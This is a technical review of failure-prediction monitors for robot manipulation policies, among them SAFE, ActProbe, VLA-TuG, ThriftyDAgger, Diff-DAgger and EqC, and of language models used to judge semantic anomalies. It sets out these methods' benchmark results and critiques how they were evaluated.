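The main tests ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as discrete tokens, on the ten long tasks of LIBERO-10, with 50 rollouts of each task. Training used 210 rollouts, which were 60 percent of those from seven tasks. The other three tasks, chosen at random, were left out of training. Further tests ran a reimplementation of π0 in another simulator, SimplerEnv, and π0-FAST on a real arm, where each of 13 tasks had 30 successes and 30 failures.

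*SAFE* compares all LIBERO rollouts of a task at the step where the shortest one ends, to keep the summed score from just reflecting how long a rollout lasted. The table gives the AUROC of the summing version. The last column gives the best AUROC among up to eleven scores that use only the policy's actions and need no failed rollouts, such as the variance of ten sampled actions.

| Policy and setting | *SAFE*, training tasks | *SAFE*, new tasks | Best action score, new tasks |
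|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The comparison favours the last column, which shows the best of many scores, picked after the fact. Still, labelled failures gave no advantage on new tasks in two of the five settings. On the real arm, they helped a great deal with the training tasks, but the AUROC fell from 0.87 on those tasks to 0.64 on new ones.

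### Do failures look alike inside the policy?

*SAFE* attributes its transfer to new tasks to a "failure zone", a region of the embedding space that failed rollouts enter regardless of the task. The evidence is a two-dimensional map of π0-FAST's embeddings, made with t-SNE, which keeps similar vectors close together. In one rollout on the map, the embedding stayed outside the zone until the robot dropped a pot.

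The maps for other policies look different. OpenVLA usually failed by freezing or shaking mid-task, and its failures formed many small clusters. On the real arm, the map showed no clear separation, which the paper attributes to more varied tasks and failures.

π0-FAST mostly failed in one way on LIBERO: its actions became unstable and the arm ended up in a strange position outside the camera's view. A shared zone may therefore reflect a shared type of failure, not a general sign of failure. An arm in a strange position is also unfamiliar. Simple distances to stored embeddings of successes and failures reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.85 on new tasks for this policy, about as good as either trained network.

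Some alarms came too early to be reactions to a mistake. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, the predictor flagged 40 percent of the failures after the first time step, when the arm had hardly moved. It must have relied on the task, the starting scene or the policy's representation of them. Such a warning can be useful, but it only predicts how hard the attempt will be.

### Which steps of a failed rollout matter?

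Both versions of *SAFE* label every step of a failed rollout as a failure, so if a robot grasps a carrot properly and then misses the bowl, the grasp is also labelled a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) use two losses to try to find the important steps from the outcome labels alone.

The first compares a failed rollout with a successful one. The highest score in the failure should exceed the highest score in the success by a margin m₁:

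loss₁ = max(0, m₁ − highest score in failure + highest score in success)

The second loss compares scores within the failed rollout. It treats the largest jump in the score as the start of the failure, and requires the average score from then on to exceed the earlier average by a margin m₂.

Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7 in a failure, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 in a success. With m₁ = 1, the first loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6, so training raises the highest score in the failure and lowers the highest score in the success. The largest jump in the failure comes at the fourth step. The scores average 0.17 before that step and 0.75 from it onward, a difference of 0.58, so with m₂ = 0.5 the second loss is zero.

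The method had higher balanced accuracy than the summing version of *SAFE* on new tasks in every test. On LIBERO-10, it scored 0.83 against 0.78 for OpenVLA and 0.89 against 0.80 for π0. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, it scored 0.71 against 0.64 for π0.5. On two sets of new tasks with a real arm, it scored 0.91 against 0.80 and 0.97 against 0.88. Its time-weighted accuracy was also higher in all these tests.

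Park and colleagues also report a gain of about 19 percentage points over a version of their own network that labels every step. That gain overstates the benefit of finding the right steps. Averaged over training and new tasks on LIBERO-10, their method beat *SAFE* itself by about 4 to 5 points.

Podolinsky and colleagues instead label when the mistake happens in each failed rollout. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, watches the rollout and marks the moment, for about one cent per failure. Their predictor, VLA-TuG, is an LSTM that learns to give a high score at every step up to the mistake. Training leaves out the steps after the mistake because they show what a failed attempt looks like rather than what comes before it.

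The early-detection score is based on a curve that plots the share of failures flagged by the time of the mistake against the false-alarm rate. It is the area under that curve up to a false-alarm rate of 40 percent, as a percentage of the maximum possible area. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of randomly chosen rollouts would score 20.

On LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark with 218 tasks in this test, other ways of labelling the steps reduced the area by 24 to 50 percent on average. Labelling everything after the mistake as a failure reduced it the most. On LIBERO-10, the differences were mostly within the noise. The network also matters. When every step of a failure had the same label, VLA-TuG scored 21.6 on skills missing from the training data, and the LSTM version of *SAFE* scored 30.1.

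VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, choosing from ten categories such as a bad grasp or the wrong object. On new LIBERO-X tasks, the three types it ranked most likely included the right one in 56 to 60 percent of cases, compared with about 40 percent for guessing. That could help a robot choose between retrying and stopping. The type labels did not consistently improve the failure alarm.

### Predicting from actions or progress

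The policy's embedding mixes information about the scene with information about the robot's behaviour, so a predictor trained on it may learn what the training kitchen looks like. *ActProbe* leaves out the scene by using two numbers computed from the action chunks: the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of successive chunks, and the magnitude of the current chunk (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Large corrections often come before a failure. A small network with about 24,000 parameters combines these numbers with the elapsed time and an embedding of the instruction.

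The network uses the instruction to determine what counts as normal for a task. On coffee-making tasks, the AUROC was 0.82 with the right instruction, 0.75 with one for a similar task and 0.40 with one for an unrelated task. Leaving the instruction out gave 0.63, so an instruction for an unrelated task was worse than none.

*ActProbe* reports an average AUROC of 0.76 in simulation from the first quarter of the rollout, but its real-robot test was much less convincing. A predictor trained on a simulated arm judged 6 of 12 rollouts correctly on one humanoid robot task and 5 of 12 on another. That was better than the summing version of *SAFE*, which got 2 and 3 right, but random guessing would get 6 right on average for each task.

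A different kind of label needs no failures at all. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* trains a linear function of π0.5's activations to estimate how much of a demonstration remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. At run time, the monitor compares this estimate τ with what the clock would suggest, where E is the usual duration of the task:

V(t) = τ − (1 − t/E)

If a task usually takes 200 steps, half of it should remain at step 100. If the estimated fraction remaining at that point is 0.8, then V = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An alarm sounds once V exceeds a threshold, so a slow but successful rollout could also trigger it.

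The estimate explained 95 percent of the variation in progress on familiar tasks, but it hardly changed when the experimenters replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction and kept the same images. The monitor could therefore show good progress while the robot moved towards the wrong object. Training on swapped instructions, with progress set to zero, fixed this but reduced the explained variation to 33 percent.

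### When the predictor meets something unfamiliar

A failure predictor is learned, so its output may be unreliable on inputs unlike its training data. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this in stages on LIBERO-X, using new tasks that were similar to the training tasks, combined familiar elements in new ways, or required a skill missing from the training data, such as pushing a button. The table gives their early-detection score. The Mahalanobis score here compares the distance to successes with the distance to failures, while the chunk comparison needs no examples of failure.

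| Test tasks | VLA-TuG | *SAFE*, LSTM version | Mahalanobis | Chunk comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks (new-skill runs) | 67.8 | 62.5 | 71.2 | 24.6 |
| Similar new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 30.6 | 28.0 |
| New combinations | 47.0 | 41.2 | 22.3 | 28.7 |
| New skill | 39.0 | 30.1 | 15.9 | 21.5 |
| Real robot, new task | 25.8 | 25.1 | 19.6 | – |

The Mahalanobis score performed best on the training tasks but worse than random alarms on a new skill. The trained networks' performance dropped less, but still a lot, and on the real robot they were barely better than random alarms.

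Thresholds also become unreliable on new tasks. VLA-TuG sets its threshold with Learn-then-Test, a statistical method that uses successful and failed calibration rollouts to limit both false alarms and late or missing alarms. A threshold passes only if both kinds of error are so rare in the calibration set that chance is unlikely to explain the low rates. For example, with 80 successful calibration rollouts and a 20 percent limit on false alarms, at most 6 of the 80 may set off an alarm. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

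In 14 runs on LIBERO-X, both limits held on the training tasks whenever the method gave a threshold. The guarantee doesn't cover new tasks, but the false-alarm limit held there in 40 to 86 percent of these cases, depending on the limit chosen. At the same limits, a constant conformal threshold stayed within the limit in at most 21 percent of runs, and a changing one in at most 29 percent.

The comparison overstates the method's advantage. The 86 percent means 6 runs out of 7, because the method gave no threshold in the other 7, whereas the conformal methods were tested on all 14. Its thresholds are also more conservative. With a limit of 20 percent, they gave false alarms in 15.5 percent of successes on new tasks and early alarms in 37.0 percent of failures. The constant conformal threshold gave almost the same rates, 15.6 and 35.3 percent, with a limit of 10 percent. An owner could therefore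 get a similar result by setting a conformal method's limit to half the acceptable false-alarm rate. Withholding a threshold is still useful, because it shows before deployment that the predictor can't meet the limits.

### Adding changed scenes to the training data

To prepare a *SAFE*-style predictor for unfamiliar scenes, *SAFECAST* adds distracting objects or rewords the instruction, runs the policy again, and uses the new rollouts both to train the predictor and to set its threshold. It then tests the predictor under other changes. The scores below are averages over many thresholds. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

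| Policy and setting | F1, always alarm | F1, *SAFE* | F1, *SAFECAST* | Area, *SAFE* | Area, *SAFECAST* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

*SAFECAST* calculates the true and false positive rates at a series of conformal thresholds and reports the area under only that part of the curve as the AUROC. If those thresholds never produce a false positive rate above 50 percent, even a perfect predictor can't score above 0.5. A random predictor would score 0.125 over that range, compared with 0.5 over the full range, so a value of 0.38 doesn't mean that the predictor is worse than chance.

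The area can also grow because the thresholds cover a wider range, even if the predictor is no better. In simulation with π0, using the changed scenes only to set the thresholds raised the area from 0.33 to 0.44. An ordinary AUROC would not have changed, because it is calculated from the scores alone.

F1 is easier to interpret, and by that measure the improvement over *SAFE* is consistent but mostly modest. For π0 on the real arm, though, most rollouts failed, so raising an alarm in every rollout would have scored higher than either monitor.

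For π0 in simulation, the extra rollouts in changed scenes also added 15 failures to an original training set of 436 successes and 16 failures. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the changes themselves and how much from having almost twice as many failures. Adding changes in lighting and texture generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

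### Do labels beat monitors that learn from successes?

Many comparisons can't show how much labelled failures help, because their novelty scores also use failure data. *SAFE* and Park and colleagues both gave logpZO and RND a second model trained on failed rollouts. *ActProbe* comes closer to a fair test. It uses logpZO in its original form and gives every trained method the same 50 rollouts per task. The table shows the AUROC from the first quarter of the rollout. RoboCasa is a simulator of household tasks, and GR00T is a VLA from Nvidia.

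| Policy and simulator | Tasks | logpZO (no failures) | Chunk comparison (no failures) | *SAFE*, summing version | *ActProbe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | training | 0.58 | – | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | new | 0.53 | – | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| π0, LIBERO | training | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| π0, LIBERO | new | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | training | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
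| GR00T, RoboCasa | new | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | training | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | new | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Labels usually helped on the training tasks, but on new tasks the benefit depended on the predictor's input. When the input was embeddings, the labelled predictor did worse than the unlabelled chunk comparison for two of the three policies that allow such a comparison. When the input was actions, it still did better for all three, by 0.02 to 0.08.

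The ranking of the labelled methods is less certain. When Podolinsky and colleagues retrained *ActProbe* on LIBERO-X, it scored 14 to 23 on new tasks, well below both versions of *SAFE* on similar new tasks and new combinations. They used a different policy and counted only alarms raised by the time of the mistake.

Other comparisons on shared rollouts favour labels more clearly. VLA-TuG beat the chunk comparison in every LIBERO-X test, including those with a new skill. In simulation, Park and colleagues' method had a balanced accuracy on new tasks 12 to 16 percentage points above that of the best score based on repeated sampling. But both groups drew only ten samples per step, far fewer than the original monitors used. None of these studies tested the success-only score that Huang and colleagues developed for surgical robots.

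Labels therefore seem most valuable when the robot will repeat the tasks on which people collected the failures. Collecting enough failures requires a policy that fails often enough. *SAFE* left out one task because the policy succeeded at it 98 percent of the time, and Podolinsky and colleagues blocked part of the camera's view in half of their LIBERO-10 rollouts to get more failures. A predictor trained on such data may partly learn to recognise a blocked view. For a policy that rarely fails, human takeovers during ordinary use could supply more representative labels.

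## Can a robot learn from human takeovers when it is about to fail?

A robot can learn from human takeovers in two ways. Its policy can be trained on the person's movements, which demonstrate what to do in a situation it was handling badly, and the moment of the takeover can serve as a training label for a failure predictor. Collecting these labels doesn't require the robot to fail, because the person usually steps in first.

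Both uses go back to DAgger, the training method that kept the video-game car on the road. In each round, the policy acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and engineers retrain the policy on the old and new examples. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that people struggle to judge the right action in an unusual situation when they don't control the robot. In later versions, the person therefore takes over and steers. In human-gated versions such as HG-DAgger, somebody watches the robot constantly and decides when to take over. In robot-gated versions, a monitor calls the person, who can do other work until then.

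### What a takeover says about failure

People take over when they think the robot is about to fail. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) use these takeovers to train a classifier. They label states just before a takeover as failures, states under human control as interventions, and the rest as normal. They keep interventions separate because people often take over in states that resemble failures, and the separation made the classifier more accurate.

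Such labels are only approximate, partly because people react late. Suppose a robot takes 20 steps per second and the supervisor needs half a second to respond. If the failure label covers the ten states before the takeover, all of them come after the mistake became visible. A monitor trained on these labels would learn to detect visible mistakes rather than predict them. A cautious supervisor may instead take over too early, such as whenever the gripper passes close to a glass, and the monitor then learns to raise an alarm near glasses.

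When a person takes over, researchers also can't observe what the robot would have done otherwise. Suppose people take over in 30 of 100 rollouts, and the policy would have recovered in 10 of those 30. If every takeover is labeled a failure, 10 of the labels are wrong, and the data don't show which ones. In simulation, researchers could check by returning to the moment of each takeover and letting the policy continue several times.

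Supervisors also differ in how often they take over. When Hoque and colleagues had ten people each watch three simulated robots, the number of takeovers per person averaged 10.6, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Some of that variation is due to chance, because the robots started from random positions. Liu, Dass and colleagues used only one supervisor per task, so their monitor may have learned one person's habits.

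Robot-gated collection can also teach the monitor to repeat its misses. If people watch only when the monitor calls them, a failure it misses produces no takeover. The states leading up to that failure then count as normal unless someone checks the outcome.

### Novelty, risk and a budget of requests

ThriftyDAgger calls for help if either of two scores is high. For novelty, it trains several policies on different random samples of the demonstrations and measures how much their actions vary. The second score, risk, is there for familiar situations that leave little room for error, such as fitting a ring over a cylinder. It depends on a network Q that estimates the chance of success after taking action a in state s:

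risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Training pulls Q towards 1 when the robot has reached its goal. Otherwise it pulls Q towards γ · Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is slightly below 1. Information about success therefore spreads backwards from the goal to earlier states.

The user chooses a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. The novelty and risk thresholds are each set so that a share α of previously visited states lies above them. With α = 0.01 and 5,000 visited states, about 50 states lie above each threshold. Together, the two tests can trigger requests at almost twice the budgeted rate. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests at 1.15 percent of steps and risk at 0.79 percent. The budget does not depend on how often the policy fails, so a policy that never failed would still ask for help.

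Control returns to the robot when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median for visited states.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that places a ring over a cylinder, starting from 30 demonstrations. The table's last column is a rough estimate that divides the number of requests for help per attempt by the increase in success rate that the help produced. SafeDAgger, an older method, asks for help when it predicts that the policy's action differs from the person's.

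| What triggers a takeover | Human actions per training episode | Success alone | Success with help | Requests per attempt with help | Requests per failure averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person watching (HG-DAgger) | 20.3 | 57% | 20 of 20 | 1.15 | 2.7 |
| Predicted difference in actions (SafeDAgger) | 19.8 | 24% | 17 of 20 | 4.00 | 6.6 |
| Novelty only | 7.8 | 49% | 18 of 20 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
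| Risk only | 35.1 | 49% | 12 of 20 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Novelty or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 43.6 | 73% | 20 of 20 | 1.35 | 5.0 |

Removing either test lowered the policy's own success rate from 73 to 49 percent, so both seem to help. But much of the improvement may come from extra teaching, since the full version received more than five times as many human actions as the novelty-only version. The risk test helps decide when to return control, so it makes takeovers longer as well as changing when they start.

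Averting failures with human help does not necessarily teach the policy to succeed alone. SafeDAgger made the most requests for help and succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts with it, but its policy alone succeeded 24 percent of the time, the same as behavior cloning with a similar amount of extra data. ThriftyDAgger trained the best policy, but it needed more requests per averted failure than a human supervisor did, partly because the better policy left fewer failures to avert.

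Human supervisors did worse when they had several robots to watch. In the study with ten people, the three robots together completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 when the people decided for themselves when to take over.

The risk score has a weakness because Q tends to rise as the task progresses, as Liu, Dass and colleagues noticed in their own tests. The discount γ alone can cause this. If γ is 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed but has 150 steps to go has a Q of 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 0.22, so its risk score is 0.78. A robot ten steps from the goal with only an even chance of success has a lower score, 0.55. A fixed threshold between these values would raise a false alarm at the start of a perfect attempt and miss real danger near the end.

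### Imagining the next few steps

The monitor by Liu, Dass and colleagues estimates where the policy's actions will lead. An encoder turns the camera images and the robot's joint readings into an embedding. The policy chooses an action from this embedding, and a learned dynamics model predicts the next embedding. The monitor repeats this process to predict ten steps ahead. The dynamics model includes randomness, so the monitor can generate 200 different futures from the same starting point.

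The monitor then checks the futures for novelty by measuring their average distance to the nearest embeddings from demonstrations. If that distance is low enough, the classifier trained on takeovers estimates whether the futures lead to failure. To filter out brief spikes, the monitor calls for help only after warnings in five of the last ten states. The person who answers watches first and may decide not to take over.

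The table shows success rates with human help after three rounds of deployment and retraining. Both methods had about the same number of interventions. The nut task is Square, the running example from earlier sections.

| Task | Imagined futures | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a square nut, simulation | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading, simulation | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Packing coffee pods, real robot | 92.5% | 57.5% |
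| Assembling gears, real robot | 82.9% | 70.0% |

These rates depend on the quality of both the policy and the alarms. For the new method, a person also watched the whole first round to provide labels, so part of its advantage may come from better training data.

A separate test compared the alarms with the decisions of a person who watched every rollout. The score was the number of time steps that both flagged, divided by the number that either flagged. The monitor based on imagined futures scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and ThriftyDAgger between 0.04 and 0.20. Even small timing errors lower this score sharply. For example, two 20-step warnings that overlap by half score 0.33. But the average gap between an alarm and the nearest takeover was 24 to 89 steps, so the monitor's timing was often far from the person's.

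*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, from the same group, extends the idea to many tasks with a system called Sirius-Fleet. Its world model learns by reconstructing camera images and predicts embeddings up to 20 steps ahead. For each task, a classifier trained on takeovers scores these predictions, and PCA-kmeans provides the novelty score. Unlike the earlier dynamics model, the world model takes only past images as input, not the proposed actions, so it can't distinguish a good action chunk from a bad one when both follow the same images.

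Sirius-Fleet relaxes its novelty threshold as the robot improves. If r is the share of the work that the robot does without human control, the threshold is this percentile of the distances in ordinary data:

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 · exp(−3.2r)

At r = 0.4, the monitor flags the most unusual 10 percent of ordinary states, and at r = 0.9 only 6 percent. (The published formula has the human share in place of r, but that would tighten the threshold as the robot improved, which contradicts the description and the graph.)

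Over three rounds, the policy's success rate without human help rose by 13 percent in simulation and 45 percent on the real robot, and its success rate with help exceeded 95 percent in both. Another test measured how closely the alarms matched the takeovers made by a person who watched constantly.

| Task | Novelty only | Takeover classifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a coffee mug | 85.1% | 87.0% | 99.4% |
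| Moving an object to a cabinet | 43.1% | 56.2% | 73.7% |
| Turning off a microwave | 54.9% | 50.0% | 74.5% |
| Turning off a tap | 11.3% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| Opening double doors | 42.8% | 63.3% | 78.4% |

The combined figures are close to what two independent signals would give, which for the microwave is 77 percent. Novelty and the classifier therefore seem to respond to different takeovers. But if the measure counts only how many takeover steps the alarms cover, a monitor that raised an alarm at every step would score 100 percent. On the tap task, the two signals together still missed more than half.

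### Predicting when the expert will step in

A novelty threshold can miss situations where a robot needs help and can also trigger unnecessary requests. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows both errors with a simulated car that requests help when disagreement among several trained policies exceeds a threshold. In one drive, the vehicle ahead suddenly turned right and the expert intervened, but the disagreement stayed below the threshold. Later in training, the disagreement triggered a request on a curve that the car was handling correctly.

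AIM learns directly when the expert would step in. It trains a score towards −1 for the expert's action and towards +1 for the policy's action if the two differ by more than a tolerance. A second training rule spreads high scores back to earlier states, so the car can request help before it reaches the difficult spot. Without this rule, the trained policy's success rate fell from 82 to 57 percent.

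With a limit of 2,000 steps of expert time, AIM produced a policy that succeeded in 82 percent of test drives, compared with 58 percent for ThriftyDAgger and 84 percent for the expert. The expert was in control for 24 percent of AIM's training steps and 21 percent of ThriftyDAgger's. The improvement came from getting help at more useful moments. On a simple navigation task, AIM used less help, about 400 expert steps instead of 2,000, and its success rate was 63 percent instead of 42.

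HG-DAgger reached 61 percent in the driving test, but it was at a disadvantage. Its expert has to watch every step, so the limit allowed it only 2,000 steps of driving, whereas AIM's car drove for 7,700 steps.

The request rate may also adapt less than the method's name suggests. The threshold is the 95th percentile of current scores across all states the car has visited under its own control. If every score falls as the policy improves, the threshold falls too, so requests become rarer only if new states score lower than these earlier ones.

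The experts in these tests were neural networks that stepped in whenever the robot's actions differed too much from their own. Human experts may react late or step in because they are nervous, so the experiments don't show how well AIM would work with human labels. A difference in actions also isn't necessarily a mistake. Hoque and colleagues had already objected that a large one may be harmless while a gripper moves through open space, but that precision matters once it starts to grasp. Cai and colleagues predict disagreement with a particular expert, which only partly overlaps with failure.

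### Testing the policy's own plan

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, use a diffusion policy's training loss to decide when the robot should call for help. After the policy plans a chunk of actions, the monitor adds noise to the chunk and measures the network's error in predicting the training target, averaged over 512 samples. The robot calls for help if this loss is above a high percentile, usually the 99th, of the losses on the training data. In most tasks, the loss must exceed this threshold twice in a row.

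Several policies may disagree just because the task has more than one good route, and sampled actions can differ for the same reason. A single policy that has learned all the routes should be able to reconstruct a plan for any of them, so its loss stays low.

To test the trigger, Lee and colleagues trained policies to succeed in roughly half of their attempts and ran 100 simulated rollouts per task without human help. Each cell shows the share of failures the trigger flagged and the share of successes it did not flag.

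| Task | Diff-DAgger | Disagreement among five policies | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% / 77% | 81% / 31% | 95% / 21% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, one expert | 83% / 92% | 100% / 11% | 100% / 2% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, two experts | 100% / 52% | 29% / 90% | 58% / 66% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% / 82% | 22% / 27% | 26% / 31% |

In the two-expert version, one expert turned the block clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Disagreement among policies then caught only 29 percent of failures. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policies already disagreed so much on the training data that the threshold became too high to detect real problems. The conflicting demonstrations also affected Diff-DAgger, which caught every failure but flagged almost half of the successes. The charger results for the two older methods are doubtful because their published accuracies,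 0.37 and 0.21, are impossible given the rates in the table.

Better timing also led to better policies. With the same number of demonstrations and camera images as input, the charger policy succeeded 84 percent of the time with Diff-DAgger and 49 percent with ordinary demonstrations. The two older triggers gave 37 and 47 percent, so asking for help at the wrong moments was no better than using ordinary demonstrations. Lee and colleagues say that in training, a false alarm only produces one more ordinary demonstration, while a miss lets the robot drift far from useful situations. When a robot is at work, a false alarm also takes up somebody's time.

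### Failing execution as the target

In *EqC* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues state that a takeover should depend on whether the policy is failing, not on whether the scene looks unfamiliar, so they label rollouts by outcome alone.

The score itself doesn't learn from these labels. EqC trains a function E, called the energy, that gives a number to each action chunk for the current observation. The policy starts from noise and adjusts the chunk in steps that increase E. Training on demonstrations also determines how much energy should remain to be gained at each point. If the chunk starts at x₀, passes through xₖ and ends at x̂, the score is

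U = average of | (E(x̂) − E(xₖ)) / ‖x̂ − x₀‖² − C(τₖ) |

Here τₖ is the fraction of the way from x₀ to x̂, and C is the expected value. For the schedule used in the experiments, C(0.5) is 1.6, so if the measured ratio halfway along is 1.9, that step adds 0.3 to the average. The real robot called for help only after U exceeded 0.2 at three replanning steps in a row. It carried out 16 actions between replanning steps, at 15 actions per second, so the call came at least two seconds after the first high score, which is too slow for a falling object.

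Zhang and colleagues tested the score on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. They used 1,203 rollouts to set the thresholds, aiming for false alarms in about 10 percent of successes.

| Trigger | Policy | AUROC | Failures caught | Successes falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | π0 | 0.843 | 61.3% | 10.2% |
| Diff-DAgger | π0 trained with EqC | 0.889 | 72.8% | 8.8% |
| EqC score | π0 trained with EqC | 0.924 | 77.9% | 8.5% |

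More than half of the rise in AUROC came with the change of policy, before the new score was introduced. Rollout length may also have contributed, because an alarm in this test required 11 high scores in a row, and failed rollouts, which run until the time limit, have more chances to produce such a streak. The AUROC of the EqC score rose from 0.888 to 0.930 as the required streak increased from 3 to 13.

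The real-robot experiments tested whether human takeovers prompted by the alarms improved the policy. Two arms had to build a tower from three blocks or fold a garment. Each method started from 18 demonstrations and collected six takeovers per round, for five rounds of stacking and two of folding. The table shows the policy's success rate without help, averaged over three repetitions of the whole process with 20 test attempts each.

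| What triggered the takeovers | Stacking, after 30 takeovers | Folding, after 12 takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0% | 25–30% |
| A skilled operator watching | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Diff-DAgger, original policy | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Diff-DAgger, EqC policy | – | 81.7% |
| EqC score | 96.7% | 98.3% |

The operators had more than three months of experience collecting robot data, but the policy learned less from the takeovers they chose than from those triggered by EqC. Hoque and colleagues found a similar result, although in their test the robot-gated method received more than twice as many human actions per episode. Here the amounts were close, with EqC takeovers lasting about 6 percent (roughly 2 seconds) longer than those the operators chose. One explanation is that the operators stepped in slightly late, after the most instructive part of the mistake. But the EqC takeovers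 could also have been longer because the situations were harder to rescue.

An AI model can also take over in place of a human. In another folding test, GPT-6 Astra practised on the robot and then took over whenever the EqC alarm sounded. After training on six of its rescues, the policy folded the garment in all 20 test attempts, compared with 30 percent of attempts before.

Training a policy on takeovers from a new task can make it worse at an old one. When the stacking policy learned from six takeovers on a cup-stacking task, its success with cups rose from 0 to 35 percent, but its success with blocks fell from 96.7 to 60.0 percent. Six more takeovers on each task brought the rates to 85.0 percent for cups and 95.0 percent for blocks. The same number of complete demonstrations gave only 60.0 percent for cups and 81.7 percent for blocks.

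Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong plan can still have a low score if it is internally consistent. A robot that smoothly reaches for the mug instead of the bowl may therefore never call for help or receive a takeover that would correct the mistake. Someone who was watching and knew the instruction could take over without being asked and provide that correction.

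## Can a language model tell a harmless anomaly from a dangerous one?

A person watching a robot can usually tell that a spilled cup matters more than a green towel, but a novelty score measures only how unfamiliar an observation is. General-purpose language models contain a great deal of information about which anomalies matter, and researchers have tried using them to decide whether an anomaly affects the robot's task.

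### Familiar objects in a misleading combination

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) begins with a Tesla driving behind a lorry loaded with traffic lights that were out of use. The car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car, and the autopilot disengaged. The car had recognised the lights correctly, and lorries and traffic lights are both common on roads. Elhafsi and colleagues call this kind of case a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of individually familiar things that misleads the system as a whole. A picture of a stop sign on a billboard is another example. In the Square task, a tablecloth printed with life-size pegs might have the same effect.

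To detect such cases, they gave a language model a written description of the scene. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into short phrases such as "car on the road". As prompted, the model judged whether each object was common, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. It then classified the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

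Tests of the language model used a driving simulator with stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on lorries, and strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. The table compares the language model with a Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, which measures the object detector's uncertainty.

| Monitor | Anomalies caught (of 50) | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
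| Language model, corrected scene descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

The scoring is lenient for all of these monitors. An anomaly counted as caught if the monitor flagged any image that showed it, while false alarms were counted image by image. At two images a second, a false alarm rate of 22 percent means a false alarm about every two seconds of normal driving. Many of these came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. Correcting the descriptions would still leave a false alarm about every six seconds.

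In normal scenes, the language model also flagged only 9 percent of the object detector's mistakes, compared with 80 percent for SCOD at a similar false-alarm rate. The language model received only a list of objects, so it had little chance of detecting errors in that list.

### Sensible judgments that don't predict failure

Elhafsi and colleagues also tested the idea on CLIPort, a policy that learned by imitation to follow written instructions. A simulated arm had to put blocks of one colour into bowls of another. In 250 rollouts, the table also held a neutral object, such as a honey dipper. In another 250, it held one that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head when the blocks were purple.

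The language model's judgments mostly agreed with human intuition. It flagged 86 percent of the lookalikes and 16 percent of the neutral objects. An autoencoder, a novelty detector that looks for images it can't reconstruct well, flagged 51 percent of the lookalikes and 24 percent of the neutral objects. Sorting the rollouts by outcome gives very different results.

| Extra object | Outcome | Rollouts | Flagged by the language model | Flagged by the autoencoder |
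|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike | failure | 136 | 113 (83%) | 70 (51%) |
| Lookalike | success | 114 | 103 (90%) | 57 (50%) |
| Neutral | failure | 114 | 17 (15%) | 33 (29%) |
| Neutral | success | 136 | 22 (16%) | 27 (20%) |

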